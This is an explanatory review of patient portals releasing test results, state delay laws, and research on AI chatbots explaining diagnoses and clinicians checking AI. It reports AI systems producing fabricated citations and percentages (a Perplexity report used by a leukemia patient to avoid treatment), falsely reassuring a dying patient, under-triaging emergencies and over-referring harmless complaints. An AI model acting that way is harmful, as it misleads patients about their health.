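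The two surveys disagree less than they appear to, because they covered different people. Everyone in Bhalla's survey had had cancer. Steitz and colleagues included anyone who had viewed a result on the portal, and three-quarters of those who described their tests reported blood tests. Most results were normal. Patients' views depend heavily on what the test is for. In a 2022 survey that Bell and colleagues cite, 57% of patients found it acceptable to get a strep throat result through the portal, but only 17% found it acceptable for a cancer test.

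The questions also differed: Steitz and colleagues asked whether people wanted to keep immediate access, while Bhalla and colleagues asked how they wanted to learn of a cancer. A patient can want immediate access and still hope that a doctor calls first. In the Steitz survey, 87% of those who had viewed results said a practitioner had contacted them about the result, before or after they saw it, so most of them were approving a system in which they also heard from a practitioner.

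Catherine DesRoches, who worked on the Steitz survey and runs OpenNotes, a campaign for open medical records, has another explanation for such disagreements. She told ONC that studies with more negative findings had often asked people to imagine getting a result, and that real experiences tend to be less negative. The patients in Dallas who would choose the portal again fit that view.

Bell's study of genetic testing fits it less well. Before testing for inherited cancer risk, counselors at the University of Pennsylvania let patients choose between seeing the result immediately and hearing it from a provider first. Of 153 patients who later answered a survey, 113 had chosen to see it immediately. Only 20 of those 113 said that next time they would want the result before a provider had reviewed it. The largest group, 51 patients, preferred a result on the portal with a message from the provider,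 which counselors had not routinely offered. All 40 who had asked to hear from a provider first would do so again.

Only 11% of the patients invited to Bell's survey completed it, and about half of those who chose immediate release heard from a counselor first anyway. Still, the answers suggest that many patients want a quick result and an explanation together, which a question about speed alone would miss. One patient, whose father had died of pancreatic cancer, misread a portal result as showing a dangerous mutation and "spiraled" until the counselor called within the hour.

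### How well patients understand what they read

Jemar Bather of New York University and colleagues analyzed a 2024 national survey that asked adults about medical tests in the past year. Among 4,982 people whose providers had offered them online records, 68.6% saw results before hearing from a practitioner, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026). Asked how well they understood the results and what they meant for their care, 34.9% of these early viewers said very well, 31.7% well, 26.8% fairly well and 6.6% poorly.

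*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) used the same survey but counted everyone who had had a test, including people without online access, and found that 58% saw their results before anyone explained them. It also counted the answer "fairly well" as a failure to understand. By that standard, a third of early viewers didn't understand their results, while one in 15 answered "poorly".

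Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026) reported that the rate of poor understanding was half as high for each extra point on a scale of how clearly patients felt clinicians explained things and involved them in decisions. Patients who had experienced discrimination in medical care had a 69% higher rate of poor understanding. In Richwine's analysis, 77% of the most digitally skilled patients understood their results well, compared with 53% of the least skilled, while education made no clear difference. Good explanations at earlier visits may have prepared patients to read their results, but patients who follow medical information easily may also rate their doctors as clearer.

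The national survey measured only how well people thought they understood their results, and it did not record whether those results were normal. Bell and colleagues checked patients' answers against their laboratory reports. Seven of 17 patients with a variant of uncertain significance, a genetic change whose effect on health is not yet known, believed their result was negative. Overall, about nine in ten patients reported their result correctly, whether they had first heard it from a provider or seen it on the portal. But 70% of the portal group had talked to a counselor before answering, so the study can't show how well they would have understood their results without one.

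Many patients look for help. In the Steitz survey, 5,318 people answered a question about whether they had sought more information. Of the 3,015 who had, about 70% had searched the internet. (The paper's text gives 39.9% because it includes people who sought nothing in the total.) Some patients now ask a chatbot instead, according to *When test results outpace care* (2026), in which the hospital system Novant Health argues for changing the rules.

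### Delaying results by law

Kentucky, Texas and California have passed laws that delay the release of sensitive results. The Kentucky Legislature (2022) set a 72-hour wait for genetic tests and for pathology or radiology reports reasonably likely to show cancer, unless the provider releases them sooner. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 keeps similar results off portals until the third day after they are final. These laws do not conflict with the federal rules, because ONC accepts delays that state law requires.

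David Gerber, an oncologist and the senior author on Bhalla's survey, pointed out in HIPAA Journal that the Texas law doesn't stop doctors from phoning patients at any time. He estimated that up to three in four patients had been getting pathology results before the doctor who ordered the test had seen the results. A delay at least gives that doctor a chance to read the report and call.

However, the law uses the type of test as a rough substitute for how bad the news is. A patient whose scan for suspected cancer turns out clear has to wait as well. Reports of severe liver or kidney disease still appear to be subject to immediate release, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

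A short delay also helps only if someone calls the patient before it ends. In Bhalla's survey, 55% of the patients who learned their result from the portal had not talked to their clinical team three days after getting it. If clinics kept to that pace, many patients in Texas would still read the report alone, three days later. The deadline may push doctors to call sooner, but these surveys do not test whether it does.

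The main objection to delaying results is that it reduces patients' autonomy and raises the risk that nobody follows up an abnormal test. Rosenbloom, Steitz and DesRoches (2026) make both points in *A new cancer diagnosis is never good*, a commentary on Bhalla's survey, and cite a review of delayed follow-up after abnormal breast screening. Robert Turer, who helped lead the Steitz survey, similarly told ONC that clinics sometimes fail to follow up, and that patients who can see a result can alert them.

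Waiting is hard on patients too. In interviews for *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, many people said that waiting for a clinician to contact them made them more anxious than receiving the result, even if it might be bad. A three-day wait may spare some patients the shock of reading bad news alone, but it prolongs the anxiety of others.

### Letting patients choose

Rosenbloom and colleagues would rather let patients decide when and how they hear their results. Federal rules already allow this. According to ONC's *Can an actor grant a patient’s request to delay the release* (2022), a hospital can hold a result at the patient's request, for no longer than the request requires. Hospitals also don't have to send an alert whenever a result arrives, according to ONC's *Do the information blocking regulations (45 CFR Part 171) require actors* (2022). If hospitals turned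 alerts off, patients could still look up their results when they wanted to, but wouldn't get a text message about them at work or in a supermarket.

Few patients get to decide whether to see their results before a practitioner can discuss them. In Richwine's analysis, only 28% of people who had had a test said anyone had given them that choice, and the figure was 27% among people with a recent cancer diagnosis. The researchers add, from their own experience, that most portal software does not let patients set the timing of particular results without custom work by the hospital.

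In one study of Dutch patients who could choose when to see their laboratory results, most chose a one-day delay, according to the review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*. Some later shortened the delay because they wanted time to prepare for appointments.

But patients may not know in advance how they will react. Novant Health tells the story of Minnie Hughes, who had a breast biopsy in 2023. Staff warned her that the result would probably reach the portal before anyone phoned, and that she could open it or wait for the call. It arrived on a Saturday during a family vacation. She opened it, couldn't understand it and texted it to her niece, a nurse, who told her that she had cancer. Even with the warning and the choice, Hughes would have preferred to hear it from a doctor. Novant proposes a 72-hour delay that patients could opt out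 of, which would protect those who never think about the setting and still give immediate access to those who want it.

A conversation before the test might prepare people better than a bare warning, but the evidence is thin. In the Steitz survey, such counseling was linked to less worry at two of the four centers, but the combined odds ratio for all four was 0.70, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.59, which is compatible with either less worry or more. The researchers also found no sign that counseling had a different effect when results were abnormal. The paper therefore doesn't support the statement by Mitchell (2023), in the press release *Patients Overwhelmingly Prefer Immediate Access to Test Results*, that counseling was linked to less worry among patients with abnormal results.

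The survey was a weak test of counseling. Its only question on the subject was whether a nurse or doctor had explained the reason for the test, and 92% said yes, so there were few people to compare them with. A patient can know why a biopsy is necessary without knowing what the report might show, when it will arrive or who will call.

The Pennsylvania counselors had that fuller conversation before each test, asking how the patient wanted to get the result and recording the answer when they placed the order. Bell and colleagues found this easy to add to a counseling session. Whatever the patient chose, the counselors also tried to reach them after the result came in, often within a couple of business days. Most medical tests do not come with a counselor, so a hospital copying this would have to decide who would contact patients.

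## Can an AI explain a diagnosis to a patient well enough on its own?

Patients who read a result alone can now ask a chatbot what it might mean before they see a doctor. Two polls found that a third of American adults have asked a large language model about their health, according to Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI*. Judith Miller, a 77-year-old in Wisconsin, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to explain a scan and felt better prepared for her appointment. Robert Wachter, a physician in San Francisco, told the magazine that he may have to spend ten minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of a chatbot's advice.

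A doctor who explains a diagnosis in person may help the patient both understand the illness and feel less alone with it. Software can do one of these well and the other badly, and researchers have mostly studied them separately. Chatbots can write clear medical prose, but it is harder to know whether patients can get the right information from a chatbot and notice when its explanation is wrong.

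### When the explanation is wrong

The most detailed evidence on wrong explanations comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. Nature Medicine published the study under a new title on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Each lay person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph twice, once with an AI's answer in view and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, close to its real accuracy.

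The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of help. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. A second also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, and a third also saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The last group read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. A separate image-recognition model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for it, whether or not it was correct.

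The table shows how much each kind of help changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The paper and the press coverage give these figures as percentages, such as "about 13%" and "about 21%", but they are percentage points. Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, which the paper reports as a 6.1% improvement. The last row also fits this reading, since ten-twelfths of 13.4 minus two-twelfths of 21.1 is 7.65, almost exactly the overall gain of 7.7.

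The two best-known figures also make the effect of the written explanation look larger than it was, because they compare having an answer and an explanation with having no AI at all. The answer alone accounted for most of the effect. Adding GPT-4V's explanation increased the gain by about five points when the AI was right and the loss by about six and a half points when it was wrong. In the study's statistical model, the extra loss was 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. A written explanation probably does mislead people more than a bare answer, but the study's estimate of how much more is very imprecise.

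### How often the AI has to be right

Whether lay people gain overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose they judge 1,000 moles with written explanations, and the AI is correct on 900 of them. A gain of 13.4 points on those 900 means about 121 more correct judgments, and a loss of 21.1 points on the other 100 means about 21 fewer, for a net gain of about 100. If the AI is correct on only 600, they gain about 80 correct judgments and lose about 84. They break even when the AI is right about 61% of the time.

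| How often the AI is right | Net change with a written explanation | Net change with the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +11.7 points | +7.4 points |
| 80% | +6.5 points | +4.0 points |
| 70% | +3.1 points | +1.6 points |
| 60% | −0.4 points | −0.7 points |
| 50% | −3.9 points | −3.0 points |

By this arithmetic, an accurate AI should explain itself, because the extra correct judgments outnumber the extra mistakes. The calculation assumes that people would rely on the AI just as much if its accuracy changed, but they would probably start to ignore a program they caught making many mistakes, and might follow it more if they had never seen it fail.

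Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Someone who mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma may make an unnecessary appointment, but someone who mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole may die. Most of the improvement in the study came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since the photographs were evenly split between harmless moles and melanomas, accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. The AI mainly helped people recognize harmless moles, which is useful but does little for a person who has cancer.

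### Why lay people believed it

GPT-4V rarely made up the features it described. More often, it cited a real warning sign that was faint or ambiguous in the photograph. In one case, the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between its two halves. Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, so a lay reader had no reason to doubt the explanation.

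When the AI was right, people relied on written explanations more than on heat maps or similar photographs, and the difference was clearest for explanations that three dermatologists had graded poorly. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. When the AI was wrong, a written explanation also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

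Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, but that for a less experienced person it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". The people who were least accurate without the AI also followed it most closely, so they were the easiest to mislead.

A much smaller comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Ten lay people and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to questions like those patients ask. The physicians' ratings clearly distinguished better chatbots from worse ones, while the lay people rated them all favorably.

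Xu and colleagues gave the doctors the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list to choose from. The doctors' first guess was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and the AI's help raised that by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI answers made no measurable difference to their accuracy, but they had little accuracy to lose, so this is weak evidence for the researchers' view that doctors resist bad advice. The comparison with 320 medical students is stronger evidence, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Still, doctors can be misled, and they deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own.

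Everyone in this study judged a stranger's skin without knowing the person's medical history. The study measured whether an explanation led people to the right answer, but not whether they understood what melanoma is or what they should do about it.

### Getting the right answer out of a chatbot

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's answer, but patients who use a chatbot have to describe their problem well enough to get a useful answer and then recognize it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested both steps with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

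Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of them, listed the conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

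When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The comparison group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

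Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 people supplied more later. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so people could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad.

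Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people sent similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tested whether people could find a diagnosis, not whether they could understand one they already had. A patient with a biopsy report can paste it into the chatbot, which should prevent much of the trouble caused by leaving out details. Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for health questions, gave more accurate advice when a case included vital signs or laboratory results. But the patient could still miss the right information in the chatbot's answer, in which case the chatbot has failed to explain the diagnosis.

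### How much newer models help

The three models were already old when the study appeared in February 2026. They came out in the spring of 2024, and the researchers collected their data between August and October of that year. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in 2025. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* reported OpenAI's figures, in which the rate of invented or false statements on medical questions fell from 15.8% with GPT-4o to 1.6% with GPT-5. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.

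Newer models therefore make fewer of the mistakes that misled people in the skin study. It's less clear how much they would have helped Bean's participants, because the older models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but don't know whether people would get better answers from them.

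A chatbot that asks more questions should help. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors learn much of what they need by taking a patient's history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors had reached the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases after reading the referral letter and taking a history.

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users who had described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user steer the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before listing possible causes. The interviewing versions were significantly more accurate, judged against diagnoses that some users reported getting from a clinician. The two that asked standard medical questions included the reported diagnosis in their top five possibilities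 78% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions did so 72% of the time. These accuracy figures don't measure what users understood from the chatbot's answers.

Two tests of newer chatbots suggest that their advice has improved unevenly. Researchers gave ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, 60 written cases in several variations. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly toward less urgent care, when the case mentioned a relative or friend playing down the symptoms. OpenAI objected that the product is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, not single answers, Advisory Board (2026) reported. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes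 a study in which almost all the models tested sent people with harmless complaints to a doctor too often, and newer models were not necessarily better.

Both studies tested advice about where to seek care, not explanations of a diagnosis. OpenAI's objection is fair but limited, since participants in Bean's study could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked and still did badly.

### Joe Riley's leukemia

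One patient's story shows how an AI's persuasive explanation can compete with a doctor's. Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, learned in 2024 that he had chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often grows slowly. That August his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him it was time to start treatment, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026).

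Riley asked for time to think. He came back convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the leukemia turns aggressive, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. Marzbani found no sign of it in Riley's symptoms, blood tests or scans. Riley had been asking several AI tools about his cancer, and in 2025 he sent Marzbani a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine, to support his decision.

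His son Ben, who writes a newsletter about the limits of AI, discovered the report on his father's patient portal and sent it to two experts whose research it cited. One of them, David Bond, found that some of the studies were barely relevant and that some percentages seemed to be made up. He didn't recognize the summary of his own work. Both experts urged Riley to listen to his oncologist.

Riley started treatment about a year after Marzbani first recommended it, and only when his health was failing, though Scientific American says that he reportedly refused it. By then he was frail, and he asked for a break after a few infusions. He died in December 2025, at 75, with leukemia among the official causes. Perplexity told the newspaper that it was saddened by his death and committed to improving accuracy.

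No one can know whether Ben Riley's father would have lived longer without the AI. "I don't think AI killed my father," Riley wrote in *The role of AI in the death of my father*. His father was afraid of hospitals, and Riley thought it possible, even likely, that he would have found other research to justify avoiding treatment. An AI system makes such a justification easier to find when it produces a scientific-looking case that supports a patient's existing fears.

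The usual advice to check what a chatbot writes did not protect Riley, though he was better placed to follow it than most people. He knew that AI makes mistakes, had published research, and often read the papers the tools cited. When his son warned him about hallucinations, he sent back one of the papers as proof. The paper was real, but it did not support the conclusion, and he lacked the medical training to see that. He also had an oncologist he liked. A patient with nobody else to ask would be even less likely to find the mistake.

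### Whether an AI can comfort people

Comfort depends less on accuracy, and chatbots can write kind sentences very well. In the PALL-AI trial, cancer patients compared empathic responses to fear and anxiety about cancer treatment, some written by an AI and others by palliative care physicians. In a later analysis that matched the responses for prompt and length, so that the AI's couldn't be preferred simply for being longer, 72.4% of patients preferred the AI's, according to the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC).

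The AI may have done better partly because its statements were all positive in tone, while the physicians' were negative, and patients preferred statements that expressed trust and joy. But a negative tone can still be kind. A doctor who acknowledges that treatment is frightening would probably be counted as negative for using a word like "frightening". A hopeful tone could also mislead someone who is dying, though it may suit someone who is nervous about treatment.

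In October 2026, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had misread her mother's cancer records, told her mother she had years left, and discouraged urgent family conversations before her mother died, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* (2026). This is one relative's allegation, but it describes a risk that a test of empathic statements can't detect, because patients could rate a false message as warm and comforting.

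A promise of support also means more from someone who can keep it. In the film experiments that van der Velden's team reviewed, anxiety fell when the doctor promised to stand by the patient. A chatbot can write the same promise, but it can't sit with the patient during chemotherapy, and it can't arrange the next appointment unless it is connected to a clinic's staff and calendar.

ChristianaCare, a hospital system in Delaware, combined AI with a human visit. It made an avatar of each doctor in its radiation oncology department, with the doctor's face and a cloned voice. Patients who already knew they had cancer watched the avatar at home for an explanation of radiation treatment before they met the real doctor. A study of 1,464 patients, presented in 2026, compared the avatar with a standard educational video. Those who watched the avatar reported less stress and more satisfaction, and understood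 their treatment better.

These results are encouraging for preparing patients for a difficult appointment, but in its announcement ChristianaCare did not report how large the benefits were or how it decided who watched which video. The avatar videos also had personalized scripts and new illustrations, so the familiar face and voice may not have caused the benefits. The avatar delivered scripted material, so the study did not test whether an AI could answer a frightened patient's questions, and every patient knew they would see a doctor soon.

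### The same words with a different label

Patients will usually know, or at least suspect, that an explanation comes from an AI. Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, tested the effect of that knowledge. They asked 249 Chinese undergraduates to imagine being unwell and consulting an online medical service. The students read a chat that ended in a diagnosis of AIDS or heart disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that described the other party as an AI, an AI working with a physician, or a human physician. For each disease, the diagnosis and treatment options were the same in all three versions.

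Students trusted the diagnosis slightly more when it was labeled as coming from a physician. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the physician's credibility at 4.85 and the AI's at 4.55. They were also more willing to accept the diagnosis and follow the advice when the source was labeled a physician (4.78) than when it was labeled an AI (4.34). The label made no significant difference to how empathic the source seemed overall, or to how optimistic or guilty the students felt afterward.

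Adding a physician to the AI did not restore trust. The students rated the AI with a physician at 4.56 for credibility, almost the same as the AI alone. If patients react the same way, a hospital can't assume telling them a doctor was involved will reassure them. The students may not have paid much attention to the physician's role, though, since they rated the two AI versions as almost equally autonomous.

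Explaining the diagnosis made a bigger difference than labelling the chat as a physician's or an AI's. Each student read a short chat that gave only the diagnosis and treatment options, then a longer one that also gave the reasons. Perceived empathy rose from 3.36 to 4.77, optimism from 3.07 to 4.24 and credibility from 4.2 to 5.12. A good explanation may therefore be comforting whoever gives it. But everyone read the short version first, so some of the improvement may have come from reading a fuller conversation right after a curt one. Once the reasons were included, the label did affect perceived empathy, which students rated at 5.08 for the physician and 4.59 for the AI for the same explanation.

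People do not always prefer to hear a diagnosis from a human. In an experiment published in 2018, researchers in the Netherlands showed 134 people a video of a small robot with a girl's face telling them they had Bekhterev's disease, a chronic rheumatic illness. The viewers rated the robot and its message more highly than participants in an earlier experiment had rated a human doctor reading the same script, and they were more willing to follow the treatment. However, the two groups were recruited at different times, the robot's novelty may have improved its ratings, and viewers couldn't ask it questions.

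The students in Guo and Chen's experiment were under 19 on average and read the chats in November 2023, when AI chatbots were still new to many people. Attitudes may have changed since then, and the illnesses in both experiments were imagined.

### A first diagnosis from an AI alone

None of these studies included anyone who first learned of a grave illness from an AI with no clinician involved. The skin study and Bean's trial used other people's symptoms, Guo and Chen's students imagined theirs, and the patients in PALL-AI and at ChristianaCare already had cancer. The AMIE study in Boston came closest, but a physician supervised every chat.

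The missing experiment would be hard to justify ethically, since researchers would have to leave some patients alone with terrible news. But they could learn a good deal from patients who already paste their portal results into a chatbot. A hospital could ask those patients the next day what they thought their diagnosis was and how distressed they were, check their understanding of it against the report, and ask again a month later. It could also offer an AI explanation to some randomly chosen patients among those who choose immediate results, and have a clinician phone everyone who chose them soon afterward.

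The answer would depend as much on what the AI is compared with as on the AI itself. Laura Adams, an adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that critics should compare chatbots with the care people can get, which may be none, and that AI is "better than nothing". That is plausible for a patient who gets a pathology report on a Saturday and can't understand it. But participants in Bean's study did no better with a chatbot than with their usual sources, and nobody has shown whether today's models would do better for a frightened person reading about their own cancer.

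## Does a clinician who checks the AI make the diagnosis more accurate?

Having a doctor check an AI's diagnoses makes them more accurate if the doctor corrects wrong diagnoses more often than they reject right ones. The usual reason for the check is that doctors are more likely to notice an error than patients, who often can't tell when an AI is wrong. As the AI improves, the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more right diagnoses to reject by mistake.

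### When a check reduces errors

Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of its diagnoses wrong. A clinician reviews them all, corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors, and replaces a share *f* of its correct answers with wrong ones. Patients then receive the AI errors that the clinician missed, plus the new errors that the clinician introduced. The joint error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If the AI alone has an error rate of *e*, the clinician's check helps only when the clinician removes more errors than they add. This happens when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *c* is the share of the AI's wrong diagnoses that the clinician corrects and *f* is the share of its correct diagnoses that the clinician changes to wrong ones.

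Even a careful clinician can easily make diagnoses less accurate overall, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and the clinician corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct diagnoses. Of 1,000 patients, the AI misdiagnoses 100. The clinician corrects 40 of those errors, leaving 60, but also overturns 45 of the 900 correct diagnoses. As a result, 105 patients (10.5%) end up with a wrong diagnosis, slightly more than the 100 with the AI alone.

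In this example, the check adds errors overall if the clinician overturns more than about 4.4% of the AI's correct answers. If a better AI is wrong only 5% of the time, that limit falls to about 2.1%. The table is also illustrative and assumes throughout that the clinician corrects 40% of the AI's errors.

| AI's error rate | Correct answers for each wrong one | Share of correct answers the clinician can overturn before the check adds errors |
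|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

When an AI is very accurate, the clinician has few errors to catch and many chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower *c* and tighten the limit further.

Like average accuracy, the formula counts all errors equally. If the 40 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 45 new ones only led to unnecessary scans, the check was well worth having. A hospital could instead weight each error by the harm it does.

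The formula also compares the clinician's check with letting the AI's answer stand. Most trials instead test whether people do better with the AI than without it. A tool can pass that test even if the people using it are less accurate than the tool alone. In the skin study, for example, the AI raised lay people's accuracy to 75.8%, but the AI alone was right about 83% of the time.

### How many of the AI's mistakes clinicians catch

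Researchers can test how well clinicians catch an AI's errors by planting some. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues did this with 44 physicians in Lahore, Pakistan, as Bihorac recounts in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026). All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each then worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. Half the physicians got accurate suggestions in every case, while the other half got suggestions containing errors in three of the six.

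In one case, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerves that control movement and is usually fatal. As evidence, it cited results from an electrical test of her muscles that the physicians had never received.

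Physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, they averaged about 23 points lower on those cases. Their training didn't stop bad advice from lowering their scores. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show how much because everyone took the course. The trial also can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because both groups had an AI to consult.

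An earlier American experiment compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI predictions. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour's team asked 457 clinicians in 13 states to assess patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous loss of lung function. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their diagnostic accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level, according to Bihorac. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on did little to restore their accuracy.

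More detailed reasons might give clinicians more to check. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians review answers that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, gave to 315 cases. One version could search medical guidelines and use other tools, and it displayed each step. In one case, its first plan was to give adenosine to a woman with asthma and a racing heart, but it changed the plan after finding a guideline that warned against the drug for people with asthma. A physician could look up the same guideline to confirm the change.

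The physicians preferred this version's reasoning in 84% of cases, but they sometimes ranked a wrong answer first. The study classifies this as over-reliance, which may be too harsh, because the physicians had to rank three models' answers and one would come first even if all three were wrong. Still, greater trust makes diagnoses more accurate only if it goes mainly to correct answers, and a preference for visible reasoning doesn't show that it does.

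### When the AI withholds its answer

If wrong predictions mislead clinicians, one remedy is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves those cases to the clinician. Developers have mostly tested this in simulations, which assume that clinicians who see no prediction will decide exactly as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

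The researchers again used cases of acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. Each has a standard treatment, so the clinicians made three yes-or-no treatment decisions for every patient. They handled three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of those six included at least one prediction that the researchers had flagged as harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, a message that the model deferred to them replaced each flagged prediction.

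The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. To imitate an imperfect filter, they also withheld a few correct ones, about 11% of those withheld. A working system would have to estimate which of its predictions were unreliable, perhaps from its own uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians respond to a filter much better than any hospital is likely to have.

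The table covers only the decisions for which the researchers had flagged the AI's prediction.

| Outcome | No AI | Flagged predictions shown | Flagged predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still missed more necessary treatment than they did without AI. The study's title presents this as a drawback of selective prediction. That is fair compared with using no AI, but clinicians who saw the wrong predictions missed just as much necessary treatment. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one, so a filter that fixes only unnecessary treatment may leave the more dangerous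 problem in place.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing AI prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other causes. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support software and by only two among those who had. Experience with such software may help clinicians interpret a missing prediction correctly, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

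The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness late in the survey could have caused some of the decline from the unaided results. It can't explain the difference between the two groups that used AI, because both saw their cases at the same stage.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of *c*. When clinicians saw the flagged predictions, nearly all of which were wrong, they still made the right decision about half the time. That is better than the 40% in the worked example, but these were yes-or-no questions, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction had the right answer. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis must still find the right one, often from a long list of possibilities. The clinicians also did better on such decisions without AI (62%), which suggests that seeing a wrong prediction first made them less likely to decide correctly.

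### When the AI is far more accurate than the doctor

The share of correct answers that a clinician would change to wrong ones, *f*, is harder to estimate. Comparisons between AI and doctors working separately give some idea of the risk. The widest gap is for Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which was more than twice as accurate as general physicians in the October 2026 study in *Science*.

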